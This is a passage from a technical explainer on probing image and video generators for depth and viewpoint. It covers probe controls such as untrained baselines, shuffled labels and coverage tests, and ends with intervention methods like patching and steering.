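| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Random weights (best layer) | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

At step 15 the noise is almost gone, so the random network receives nearly all the depth information in the picture. A probe on its activations still does badly, which rules out the probe computing depth by itself. The trained network has put depth into a form that a weighted sum can extract.

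The autoencoder is a harder test because, like the U-Net, it is a trained network. Even on a finished picture, a probe on the autoencoder estimates depth poorly, though it finds the main object reasonably well. Depth is therefore much easier to read from the U-Net than from the autoencoder.

Neither comparison shows that the probe reads distance. A trained network has many features that a network with random weights lacks, such as responses to floors, skies and faces, each of which tends to appear at a typical distance. A linear probe could add up these responses to produce a decent depth map. The scores suggest that Stable Diffusion v1 encodes something from which relative depth is easy to compute, and Chen and colleagues needed interventions to show more than that.

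### Does depth appear before the picture does?

The hotel room, whose layout the probe could read at step 5, was typical, since scores across the test pictures barely changed after that step. The probe could read the object mask even sooner, at step 2 in one example, when TRACER still failed. Chen and colleagues describe depth as developing surprisingly early.

The comparison with MiDaS favours the probe for several reasons. MiDaS wasn't built for noisy images, whereas each probe was trained on activations from the same step at which it was tested. The probe receives those activations after the U-Net has begun to separate the picture from the noise, while MiDaS receives the two mixed together. The U-Net also has the prompt, which MiDaS lacks, and a prompt for a hotel room narrows down the layout considerably. The autoencoder's score at step 5 has some of the same problems, because Chen and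 colleagues gave it noisy latents as well.

A fairer rival would use the model's own estimate of the clean picture. At every step, subtracting the noise that the U-Net predicts gives an estimate of what the finished latent will be:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

This usually looks blurred rather than noisy when decoded into pixels. One could train a separate depth reader on these blurred pictures for each step, using the same 246 images and labels. The reader would need to be reasonably good, such as a linear probe on DINOv2's features. A linear probe on the autoencoder would be too weak a baseline, since it reaches only 0.84 on finished latents.

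If the rival did as well as the probe at step 5, the early depth map would be unremarkable, because the model's rough picture of a room would already contain rough depth. If the probe did clearly better, the activations would contain spatial information that the model had not yet put into its estimate of the picture, which would be a much more interesting result. Chen and colleagues report no such comparison, so we can't tell from their data which is true.

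Even a clear win would show how easily the layout can be read, not when it forms. The sampler adds no new randomness after the start, so the prompt and starting noise determine the finished picture, and with unlimited computing power one could in principle work out the depth map before the first step. The probes show that after about a third of the steps, a weighted sum of the model's activations is enough to recover it. Chen and colleagues also changed depth by altering only the first three steps, which suggests that the layout settles early, though not that it settles before the rough picture.

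### Which of two regions is farther away

Zhan and colleagues wanted a test that would work for any model and any property, so they turned everything into yes-or-no questions about two regions of a real photograph. For depth the question is whether region A is farther away on average than region B. They averaged the activations over each region to get two vectors, *v*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>B</sub>, and trained a linear classifier on the difference. Since

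$$w \cdot (v_A - v_B) = w \cdot v_A - w \cdot v_B$$

the classifier in effect gives each region a score and checks which is higher. It has to get only the order right. Training used 400 images from NYUv2 with about 15,000 pairs of regions, and testing used 654 other images with about 25,000 pairs.

The depth scores are areas under the ROC curve, scaled so that 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. DINOv2 scored 99.7, Stable Diffusion 99.6, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) 99.2, and DINOv1 97.1. Even VQGAN, an older image generator, reached 91.8. With scores this high, the test hardly separates the models. Zhan and colleagues compared them only with random guessing, so it is also unclear how well a classifier would do given only each region's position in the frame.

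Their other questions are harder, and some say more about geometry. Asked whether two surfaces are perpendicular, Stable Diffusion scored 86.0, DINOv2 82.1, OpenCLIP 71.8, DINOv1 71.3 and VQGAN 62.0. Stable Diffusion also led, with 96.3, on whether two regions lie in the same plane. On occlusion the two leading models scored only about 84 to 85. (That question was not which object is in front, but whether two separate patches belong to one partly hidden object.)

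Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean the network doesn't model a property well, or only that the property needs more than a linear probe. For perpendicular surfaces, the probe is part of the problem. When the order of the regions doesn't affect the answer, they gave the classifier the absolute difference between the two regions' vectors, number by number. Suppose a layer stored surface normals perfectly, with the first number for left and right and the second for up and down. A floor and a side wall would differ by (1, 1), two facing side walls by (2, 0), and a floor and ceiling by (0, 2). With weights *p* and *q*, the classifier's scores would be *p* + *q*, 2*p* and 2*q*. Only the first pair is perpendicular, so only its score should exceed the threshold. But *p* + *q* is halfway between 2*p* and 2*q*, so it can't be higher than both. The probe would therefore get some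 questions wrong even though the layer stored the normals perfectly.

### Depth and normals at every pixel

El Banani and colleagues asked for more detail. Their probes had to predict a depth and a surface normal for every pixel, in photographs of rooms from NYUv2 and of single objects from a collection called NAVI. They tested 26 versions of well-known models, mostly recognition models, all with frozen weights. One of their scores for depth is the share of pixels for which

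$$\max\left(\frac{\hat{d}}{d}, \frac{d}{\hat{d}}\right) < 1.25$$

so for a surface 4 metres away, any prediction between 3.2 and 5 metres counts as correct. For normals, they counted predictions within 11.25 degrees of the right direction.

They also tested, without training a probe, whether a model's features for one point on an object stay similar when the camera moves. For each position in one photograph, they found the position in another photograph with the most similar features and checked whether the two showed the same point. The table gives some of their results in percent. The matching results are from the best of four layers.

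| Model | Depth within 25%, rooms | Normal within 11.25°, rooms | Correct matches, camera moved 0–30° | Correct matches, camera moved 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93.4 | 62.0 | 94.4 | 32.0 |
| DeiT III (trained to classify) | 86.9 | 39.6 | 91.5 | 26.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 82.6 | 58.3 | 91.2 | 11.5 |
| MiDaS | 78.7 | 49.6 | 83.2 | 22.9 |
| SigLIP | 63.8 | 30.7 | 41.7 | 12.7 |
| CLIP | 52.1 | 28.9 | 42.3 | 10.7 |

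MiDaS outputs a depth map, so it certainly uses its internal depth information. Yet probes read depth better from DINOv2, a classifier and an image generator, even though El Banani and colleagues tested a larger version of MiDaS than of the other models in the table. This may be because the probe received activations from MiDaS's main network without its trained output stage, and because MiDaS learned relative depth while the probe had to predict depth in metres. Even so, using the probe scores to rank the six models by how much they use depth would put the only one that certainly does in fourth place.

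The gap between CLIP's result here and the 99.2 that Zhan and colleagues measured may come partly from size, since they used a far larger version. The tasks also differed. Zhan and colleagues supplied the outlines of the regions and asked only for their depth order, so a model could succeed with a rough idea of what tends to be far away. El Banani and colleagues asked for the depth in metres at every pixel, and the CLIP probe's blurry maps suggested to them that it had learned little beyond rules of thumb, such as that floor pixels are close. On single objects, where such rules help less, only 25% of its predictions were within the limit, against 69% for DINOv2.

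Models trained on captions can still encode depth. El Banani and colleagues tested CLIP models that had different architectures but were trained on the same image collection. On rooms, the vision transformer scored 52% and a convolutional network scored 78%. They couldn't find a single cause for the gap. All the models in their study were public releases with different training data and recipes, so comparing them can suggest explanations but can't establish them. DINOv2 may also have had an advantage, since its makers used NYUv2, among other collections, to choose its training images.

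Models that did well on depth generally did well on normals, but the errors on the two tasks were only weakly correlated. For DINOv2 on NYUv2, the correlation between depth errors and normal errors was 0.37 across images and 0.13 across pixels. If both probes read one internal model of the visible surface, we would expect their errors to fall in roughly the same places. El Banani and colleagues think the two probes rely on different visual cues.

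Every model is much worse at matching points once the camera has moved far around the object. Stable Diffusion drops from 91% to below 12%. In photographs of chairs, it wrongly matches one leg to another and one corner of the seat to another, as if it combined "chair leg" with "on the right of the picture". El Banani and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent within a view but not in three dimensions.

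This counts against the idea that the models build a lasting three-dimensional model of an object, but much less against the idea that they encode depth. When the camera moves, the depth of a point usually changes, so features that encode depth should change too. Encoding depth perfectly would therefore make it harder to match points between views.

### Is an adapter still a probe?

Some researchers have had a generator draw the depth map itself. Bhattad, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, worked with StyleGAN, an older kind of generator that turns a code *w* into a picture *G*(*w*) in one pass. As Zhan and colleagues describe it, they searched for offsets that would yield depth maps, normal maps, shading and albedo (the colour of a surface without the effect of lighting). The idea is to find one offset *d* such that

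$$G(w + d)$$

is the depth map of the scene in *G*(*w*), with the same *d* for every picture. An offset is a single list of numbers and can't contain a method for estimating depth. If the same one works for thousands of different scenes, the information about each scene has to come from the generator. In that respect the evidence is about as good as a linear probe's. But the generator is now producing something it never produces in normal operation, so the result doesn't show that depth helps it to produce ordinary pictures.

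Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models: What do they know?*, recovered maps of this kind from several generators with small adapters. The usual sort of adapter leaves a layer's weight matrix *W* in place and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If the thin matrices are 8 numbers wide, the correction to a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix has about 20,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 1.6 million in the original matrix. The correction still has 16 times as many adjustable numbers as Chen and colleagues' linear probe, and an adapter usually changes many layers.

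The adapter's effect on the network matters more than its size. A probe reads activations that the original model computes, whereas an adapter changes what the layers compute, and each later layer works on the changed output of the ones before. Success therefore shows that the original network was only a small change away from producing depth maps. The network may have encoded depth already, or it may have had all the features needed to compute it, which the adapter then combined.

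An adapter can give a network a new ability while leaving its features almost unchanged. DINOv2 processes each photograph separately, so it can't compare views on its own. Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan (2025), in *Multi-View Foundation Models*, added attention layers that pass information between several photographs of a scene, gave the model the camera positions, and trained it to match corresponding points. Matching improved significantly, yet the new features stayed very close to the old ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 on scenes of the kind used for training (1 would mean the same direction).

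An adapter is not strictly a probe, and a depth map obtained with one is weaker evidence that the original model encodes depth. The evidence gets stronger as the adapter and its training set get smaller. It would be stronger still if the same adapter failed on a network with random weights, for the same reason this comparison helps with ordinary probes.

### Video generators

Stable Diffusion, CLIP, DINOv2 and the other models in these tests all date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores describe older models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, tested video generators, including WAN2.1, Open-Sora 2.0 and CogVideoX. When a camera moves past a scene, near things shift across the frame faster than far things. This parallax is evidence of distance that a still picture doesn't contain, so a video model can infer depth without relying on picture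 cues.

Huang and colleagues took four frames from each clip and trained a probe to predict a depth map for each frame, the position of every visible point in a coordinate system shared by all four frames, and the movement of the camera. The clips came from CO3Dv2, in which the camera circles single objects, and DL3DV, which contains large, cluttered scenes. The labels came from VGGT, a network that reconstructs scenes from many pictures. VGGT received all the frames of a clip, while the probe got features for only four, so the labels were more accurate than the probe's predictions could be expected to be.

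Huang and colleagues used a probe much more complex than a weighted sum. It has four blocks of attention layers, each 1,024 numbers wide, and three output stages, for a total of tens of millions of weights. A network of that size might reconstruct a good deal by itself, so they ran two comparisons. They trained the same probe on DINOv2, which processes each frame separately, so that only the probe could connect the frames. They also trained it on Fast3R, a network built to predict three-dimensional points from several pictures.

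| Model | Point error, objects | Depth error, objects | Point error, scenes | Depth error, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 0.209 | 2.814 | 0.534 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 0.231 | 1.748 | 0.608 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 1.306 | 0.445 |
| WAN2.1 (14 billion parameters) | 0.284 | 0.151 | 1.051 | 0.323 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.145 | 1.379 | 0.514 |

WAN2.1 comes close to Fast3R on objects and beats it on scenes. Fast3R had an advantage on objects because it had trained on that collection, but it had not trained on the scenes. The labels come from VGGT, which builds on DINO features, so any bias in them should favour DINOv2. Yet DINOv2 has by far the largest point errors. It is much more competitive on depth within single frames, where it even beats CogVideoX. This suggests that the best video generators' advantage over DINOv2 is largely in fitting several views together.

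Huang and colleagues then halved the width of the probe. On scenes, WAN2.1's point error rose by a quarter, from 1.051 to 1.317. Results for the other models they retested also got worse, but the ranking didn't change. The absolute errors therefore depend partly on the probe. The differences between models are more reliable, because every model was tested with the same probe design.

More training on geometry didn't always improve results, and neither did more parameters. Aether, a version of CogVideoX with extra training on 3D tasks, did better than the original on scenes but slightly worse on objects, possibly because its extra data consisted mostly of large synthetic scenes. The 14-billion-parameter WAN2.1 had 23% lower point errors than the 1.3-billion-parameter version, but its training also included better data. The 5-billion-parameter CogVideoX did 2% worse than the 2-billion-parameter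 version. As with still images, probes worked best on the middle layers and at low, but not the lowest, noise.

Huang and colleagues also repeated the matching test across views and found further evidence that a model can do well at matching without doing well at depth. DINOv2 matched points very well but had the largest point errors of any model. The video generators matched points less well than other models with similar point errors. One reason may be that researchers add noise to get activations from a diffusion model. The noise differs from place to place, so two positions that show the same corner of a table end up with different features, even when a probe can recover the corner's position from both.

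## Checking that a probe reads depth and not simpler picture cues

A depth probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. On photographs of rooms, a predictor that outputs the same depth map every time gets about 42% of pixels within 25% of the right distance. The probe on CLIP got 52%, only about 10 percentage points more. Researchers use controls like this to rule out explanations of a good score that don't involve the model having learned about depth, but each control rules out only some of them.

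### An untrained copy of the network

To find out whether the network's training matters, researchers train the same probe on activations from a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe does as well on the copy, its score comes from the picture, the architecture or the probe itself, not from anything the network learned.

Untrained layers with random weights can improve a probe's accuracy. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), the untrained layers of a small network for recognising handwritten digits reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2%. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that linear probes predicted several chemical properties from the activations of a network trained to generate molecules, but did almost as well on an untrained copy. The probes were therefore not evidence that the network had learned any chemistry.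 For drug-likeness, the main property, the scores were 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. For molecular size and weight, the untrained copy scored slightly higher.

Depth probes have passed this test by a wider margin. Chen and colleagues' probes did far worse on a copy of Stable Diffusion with random weights than on the trained model. But a probe on an untrained model can still beat a constant guess, as *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) found with a vision transformer. Sanghavi's explanation is that the position encoding gives even an untrained transformer a clue to depth.

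Beating the untrained copy shows only that training helped, since what it added could be a detector for floors.

### The model's input

Researchers can also train the same probe on the network's input, such as the patch vectors before the first layer. Layers can't add information about the scene, so if a probe on a later layer does better, it is because the information there is easier to extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare this to decryption. An encrypted document and its plain text contain the same information about the document's topic, but only the plain text is much use to a reader without the key.

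A probe on the network's input is a weak baseline when the probe reads one position at a time. At the input, it gets a single patch, perhaps of blank wall, from which nobody could judge distance. A few attention layers later, the activation at that position also contains information from the rest of the picture. The probe may then do better only because the activation indicates that the photograph shows a small bathroom.

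### Pixel position alone

The 42% predictor comes from *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* (Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus, 2014). It is the pixel-by-pixel average of the training photographs' depth maps, used as the prediction for every test photograph. On the indoor NYU photographs, it came close to Make3D, an earlier system that estimates depth from image features and got 45% of pixels within the limit. On an error measure that ignores the scene's overall scale, the average map did better than Make3D (0.304 against 0.325, where lower is better), partly because many of the photographs break Make3D's assumption that the camera is level. The paper's own network got 61% of pixels within the limit.

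Position predicts depth indoors because rooms are fairly alike and people photograph them in fairly similar ways. Most people hold a camera at roughly the same height, so bare floor at a given height in the frame is at much the same distance in any room. Further up the frame, the line of sight hits a wall, usually within a few metres, so depth doesn't vary much there either. Tilted cameras and furniture weaken the pattern but don't remove it. On street scenes filmed from a car, where the camera's height and tilt hardly change, the average map got 56% of pixels within the limit, compared with 69% for the trained network.

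Judged against the average map, DINOv2's 93% on indoor photographs is far beyond anything position could explain. (The comparison is rough, because the two studies didn't process the images in the same way.)

A probe that beats the average map may still be using height in the frame. Van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth could estimate the distance to kinds of obstacle it had never seen in training, but only if there was a strong edge where the obstacle touched the ground. Its estimate depended on the height of that contact point. The top of a wardrobe and the wall beside it are at the same height in the frame, so the average map gives them nearly the same depth. A network that finds the foot of the wardrobe can give them different depths using only height in the frame. The rival predictor would need to be given the point where each object meets the floor to rule this out.

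Subtracting the average map's score from the probe's score can also hide what a layer encodes. Suppose the depth at each point is the average for that pixel plus an uncorrelated deviation specific to the room, and the average accounts for 75% of the variance. If a layer encodes only the deviation, a probe on that layer explains 25% of the variance and the average map explains 75%. The difference is minus 50 points, which makes the layer look worthless even though it contains exactly the information the average map lacks.

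Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the baseline to both probes:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

Here *B* is the baseline, *h* is the activations, and Perf is the probe's performance. The zeros replace the missing activations. In the example, the first probe explains 100% and the second explains 75%, so the layer contributes 25 percentage points. For depth, *B* should be the average depth at that pixel rather than just its row and column, because a linear probe can't turn a row number into a depth curve that rises along the floor and flattens at the wall.

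Conditional probing can change conclusions about which layers matter. When Hewitt and colleagues probed RoBERTa, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb, ordinary probing suggested that later layers lost the information. Conditional probing showed that those layers lost only the information available from the word itself and kept the information that came from context. Depth scores also tend to fall in late layers. Some of that fall could come from layers losing information about pixel position while keeping information about the particular scene.

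### Shuffled labels

Researchers can also keep the activations unchanged and randomly shuffle the depth values across all pixels and photographs. This removes any real relationship between activations and depth, so a probe trained on the shuffled values should score at chance on new photographs. A better score would suggest a mistake, such as the same photograph appearing in both the training and test sets.

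A probe that relied entirely on texture would pass this test, because scrambling the depth values breaks their link to every picture cue as well as to distance.

A partial shuffle, in which researchers swap whole depth maps between photographs, is more informative. Each photograph gets the wrong map, but the maps still tend to show nearby floor at the bottom of the frame. A probe trained on these labels can learn the average map and little else, so its score shows how much position contributes for that probe and layer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. Its probes predict whether copying in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. Shuffling the labels only among states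 at the same position preserves that pattern. Probes trained on the true labels beat those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of about 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can also learn a task by itself, given activations that merely identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much room a probe has to do this. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and probes that label words by part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be a verb. No language model has learned these labels, so a probe can only succeed by working out which word it is looking at and memorising the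 label. They then defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task. But the large probe can memorise nearly the whole random vocabulary, so its score of 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it also often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun when the correct label was singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the large probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself.

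Selectivity can also correct a misleading comparison with an untrained network. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version, which suggests that training added almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Words were harder to identify from the trained layer, so the probe must have reached about the same accuracy with less help from memorised words.

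*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is a poor match for the real one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives each word only one label, so the best solution is to memorise the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a model's activations can't help with random labels. Its own probing method scored 74% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels with the probe's help. A probe that memorises needs a long description, so researchers don't have to tune its size to keep it selective.

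For depth, the obvious counterpart of a word is a grid position. Researchers could assign each position a random depth, keep it the same in every photograph, and train the probe on those labels. If the probe succeeds, it can recover position from the activations, and its score on real depth may partly reflect position. They could run the same test with object categories, for example by labelling every chair as 7 metres away and every bed as 2 metres away. Low selectivity in either test would be a warning but not proof, because a probe that can use position or category may not rely on it when predicting real depth.

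### Ding's coverage test

All these controls share a weakness because researchers usually train and test a probe on pictures taken in much the same way. In such pictures, a few simple measurements may predict depth, or any other spatial property, as well as a real understanding of the scene would. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) addresses this by testing probes on camera positions unlike those used to train them. Its probes predict viewing direction, but the same method could be used for depth.

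Each of Ding's 48 computer-generated scenes has a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. The probe has to predict α, the horizontal angle between the camera's line of sight and the perpendicular to the line joining the spheres, so α is zero when the camera faces the pair squarely. As the camera moves around the spheres, the renderer adjusts the camera's focal length and orientation to keep their centres on the same two pixels. A predictor therefore cannot infer α from the objects' positions in the frame alone. The spheres' apparent size, shading and shadows still change, as does the look of the floor.

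For each sphere, Ding averaged a model's activations over a small square at its centre. The square always lies inside the sphere, so any information about the floor or the shadows must have reached it through the model's layers. A linear probe then predicted cos α and sin α, which together give the angle α. Predicting the angle directly would treat 359 degrees and 1 degree as far apart. Random guesses would be wrong by 90 degrees on average.

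The training cameras moved along six circles that pass through both spheres, in 33 scenes. The test cameras moved along four ellipses around the pair, in eight other scenes. Because the circles reach the far side of the pair only at close range, parts of the ellipses lie well away from any training camera. Ding measured the distance from each test camera to the nearest training camera, in units of the distance between the spheres. The 200 views below 0.25 count as within the range of the training cameras, and the 203 views at 0.5 or more count as outside it.

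For comparison, Ding built decoders that use only measurements from the picture, not data from any model. The best was a small neural network that received the position and area of each sphere's outline, along with the area, offset and shape of its shadow. Ding also trained a linear probe on each model's input. The table gives the average errors in degrees, and its last column is for a separate test, the shared plane.

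| | Within range | Outside range | Model's input, within range | Fit of shared plane (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 4.5 | 6.5 | 30.6 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) | 6.5 | 22.3 | 40.1 | 0.87 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 20.6 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 28.6 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 20.0 | 0.69 |
| MAE | 2.1 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 0.53 |
| CLIP | 2.6 | 8.0 | 16.2 | 0.54 |
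| SigLIP | 3.0 | 7.5 | 19.3 | 0.41 |
| Outlines and shadows, neural network | 2.4 | 63.4 | – | – |
| Outlines only, linear | 9.3 | 101.6 | – | – |

(The first four models generate images. MAE is a self-supervised model trained to fill in hidden patches.)

Within the range, the small network has an error of 2.4 degrees, which matches the best models. A probe error of 2 or 3 degrees there is therefore not strong evidence of an internal sense of viewpoint, because measuring outlines and shadows could give the same accuracy. Outside the range, the small network's error rises to 63 degrees, while the probes on seven of the eight models stay between about 6 and 8 degrees and the probe on SD3 reaches 22.

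The probes' better extrapolation comes from the models' layers, not just from the probes being linear. Flexible networks often go wrong beyond their training data, but the linear decoder of outlines did even worse than the network, and linear probes on the models' inputs were off by between 73 and 98 degrees outside the range.

The test rules out only the particular picture measurements that Ding gave to the decoders, combined in the ways that those decoders learned. A formula based on the laws of perspective might give the direction from similar measurements, and it would work anywhere. The measurements also omit the floor. When Ding gave each scene a different floor and retrained the probes, the error outside the range rose from 6.5 to 39.8 degrees for PixArt-α and from 6.8 to 16.7 for DINOv2, while varying the light made little difference. The regular chequered floor may therefore have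 been an important cue in the main experiment, at least for PixArt-α.

The test also does not show that the models themselves can handle unfamiliar viewpoints. The positions outside the range were new to the probe, but the models had probably seen pictures from many angles in training.

The same approach would work for depth. Researchers could train a depth probe on photographs taken at a height of 1.5 metres and test it on photographs taken at 0.75 metres. At any pixel showing bare floor, the true distance would be half its training value, so the average map would overestimate it by a factor of two. A probe that stayed accurate would have to be getting its distances from something other than the average map.

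### One plane for all scenes

A probe can succeed without the model storing direction in any orderly way, so Ding also asked how the information is arranged. For each camera path, Ding subtracted the average activation, which removes whatever stays constant along the path, such as the colours of the spheres. The remaining part is $\tilde{h}$, and the hypothesis is that

$$\tilde{h}(\alpha) \approx W \begin{bmatrix} \cos\alpha \\ \sin\alpha \end{bmatrix}$$

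where *W* has two columns, each as long as the activation vector. As the camera circles the spheres, the activations should trace an ellipse in the plane that these two columns span. This reverses the usual direction of a probe, because it predicts the activations from the angle. It is also stricter, since the same *W* has to work in every scene. The score, *R*², is the share of the variation in new scenes that the fit explains.

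The fit was best when Ding used the difference between the activations at the two spheres. For PixArt-α, this difference explained 71% of the variation, compared with 5% for either sphere alone. When Ding shuffled the labels, the average score over 100 shuffles was 0.000. Ding had to add noise to get activations from PixArt-α, and used the same noise for all views of a scene. When each view had its own noise, the fit fell to 34%.

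A plane within a single scene would be no surprise. If the camera goes all the way round, the activations must return to where they started. Any smooth, repeating pattern is a sum of waves,

$$\tilde{h}(\alpha) = \sum_{k \ge 1} \left( a_k \cos k\alpha + b_k \sin k\alpha \right)$$

and the slowest wave, with *k* = 1, lies in the plane spanned by *a*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>1</sub>. So almost anything that changes gradually as the camera circles will produce some such plane, including a simple response to brightness. What needs explaining is that one plane fits scenes with different object sizes and spacings, and accounts for so much of the variation.

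A plane fitted on the original spheres also works almost as well when the light, the floor or the colours vary, and it transfers in part to cylinders and cubes. But Ding points out that a picture cue that varies with α in the same way in every scene would also produce a shared plane. The relative size of the two spheres varies in this way.

A strong plane doesn't guarantee a good probe, either. SD3 has the strongest plane of the eight models, but its probe extrapolates worst. MAE and Stable Diffusion 1.5 have much weaker planes, and their probes are the most accurate within the range.

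### Where the coverage test breaks down

The extrapolation often fails with other shapes. Ding replaced the spheres with cylinders or cubes and retrained the probes. The errors stayed below 5 degrees within the training range, and outside it they were as follows.

| Error outside range | PixArt-α | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Cylinders | 67.8 | 54.6 |
| Cubes aligned with the pair | 34.3 | 69.5 |
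| Cubes at an angle that varies between scenes | 9.8 | 31.7 |

A cube aligned with the pair shows different faces as the camera moves around it, so a probe can easily use the faces to read direction. But how much of each face is visible also depends on the camera's elevation. Every view outside the training range has an elevation that the training cameras never had at a similar viewing direction. A probe that learned to use the faces, or the visible top of a cylinder, would therefore make errors on these views. Cubes at varying angles don't provide this consistent cue, and PixArt-α's probe extrapolates well with them.

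Every view outside the range also has an unfamiliar elevation, so Ding's data can't separate the two effects. This also matters for the main result, because a sphere's outline looks much the same from any height, and spheres may have made the extrapolation easier than most objects would. But the failures with cylinders don't show that the models lack a code for direction. A probe is fitted to whatever predicts best in training, so it may have relied on an easier signal even if a good one was available.

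Ding also ran an even harder test with scanned household objects in realistic lighting on textured floors, using a different pair in each scene. No model had a plane shared across pairs, and the best fit was 0.14, for Stable Diffusion 1.5. PixArt-α had a separate plane for each pair, which explained about a quarter of the variation, but one would expect such planes anyway. Probes fitted within a single scene were accurate to a few degrees inside that scene's range and failed outside it.

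Some probes trained across many scenes did better. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 the error was 6.8 degrees within the range and 14.4 outside, and for MAE it was 11.9 and 21.8. PixArt-α and SD3 were off by more than 90 degrees outside the range, which is worse than guessing. The small number of scenes may explain part of the error, since a linear probe had to separate direction from the appearance of dozens of unrelated objects using only 33 of them. DINOv2's error outside the range fell from 47.5 to 28.2 degrees when Ding averaged over larger squares, so some of these figures depend on how much of each object the probe receives.

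### What a probe that passes every control establishes

A depth probe passes these tests if it does much better on the trained network than on an untrained copy, the input or the average map, scores at chance with shuffled labels, can't memorise random ones, and stays accurate for cameras unlike those in its training set. Few published depth probes have been through all of these tests. If one passed, we could be fairly confident that training led the layer to encode something close to distance, in a form that a simple predictor can extract. We still wouldn't know whether the network uses that information, because none of the controls changes anything inside the network and measures the effect.

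A probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Ravichander and colleagues' probes could read tense from networks that had no reason to track it, and they weren't memorising verbs, since none of the test verbs had appeared in training. Editing Ding's plane in PixArt-α changed the look of the objects but not the viewpoint. In the toy network with the crate, even the unused number *v* would pass every control.

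## Designing an intervention and the checks it needs

Overwriting the crate network's two hidden numbers one at a time showed which of them it used. In a real image model, depth usually involves hundreds of numbers that also encode other properties, so researchers edit along a direction, a list of weights as long as the activation vector. In the formulas below, *h* is the activation at one position in the picture, *r* is a direction scaled to length one, and *r* · *h* is how far *h* extends along *r*.

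### Five kinds of edit

The simplest edit projects the direction out:

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$$

This makes *r* · *h* zero for every picture. If the output gets worse, the model was probably relying on something along *r*. But zero may be a value that never normally occurs. In the crate network, with *r* = (1, 0), the edit sets *u* to 0, and the output formula then divides by zero. Researchers can avoid this by using *m*, the average of *r* · *h* over many pictures:

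$$h' = h - (r \cdot h - m)\,r$$

This edit made the crate network draw every person at the same height. Both edits erase differences between pictures, so they can show that the output depends on those differences, but not that it follows distance, because neither edit gives the network a new distance.

Patching does. It replaces the part of picture B's activation that lies along *r* with the matching part from picture A:

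$$h_B' = h_B + (r \cdot h_A - r \cdot h_B)\,r$$

If the crate is 8 metres away in A and 2 metres away in B, patching *r* from A into B should shrink the person in B from 400 pixels to 100. The patched value is one that a real picture produced. The two pictures should differ only in distance, because if A is also darker than B and *r* responds to brightness, the patch carries over the darkness too.

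Steering needs no second picture. It adds a chosen multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

Researchers can vary α and check whether objects recede gradually as it grows and come closer when it is negative. The danger is that a large enough α will push the activation far beyond anything a picture produces. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, avoid choosing α by swapping one direction for another:

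$$h' = h - (r_A \cdot h)\,r_A + (r_A \cdot h)\,r_B$$

The intervention replaces direction A at each position with an equal amount of direction B. When the directions stood for colours, this made Qwen, a model that answers questions about pictures, describe a red rose as blue.

The last kind of edit starts from a trained probe *g* and a depth map *d*\* that the researcher has chosen. It changes the activations in small steps of size η, each in the direction that most reduces the probe's error *L*:

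$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\,\nabla_h L\big(g(h),\, d^*\big)$$

The steps stop when the probe's output matches *d*\*. Chen and colleagues used this method to move the motorbike. Because the edit can change every position at once, it can test whether the model's output follows a whole new layout, but any fault in the probe also affects the edit.

### Why an accurate probe can give a bad direction

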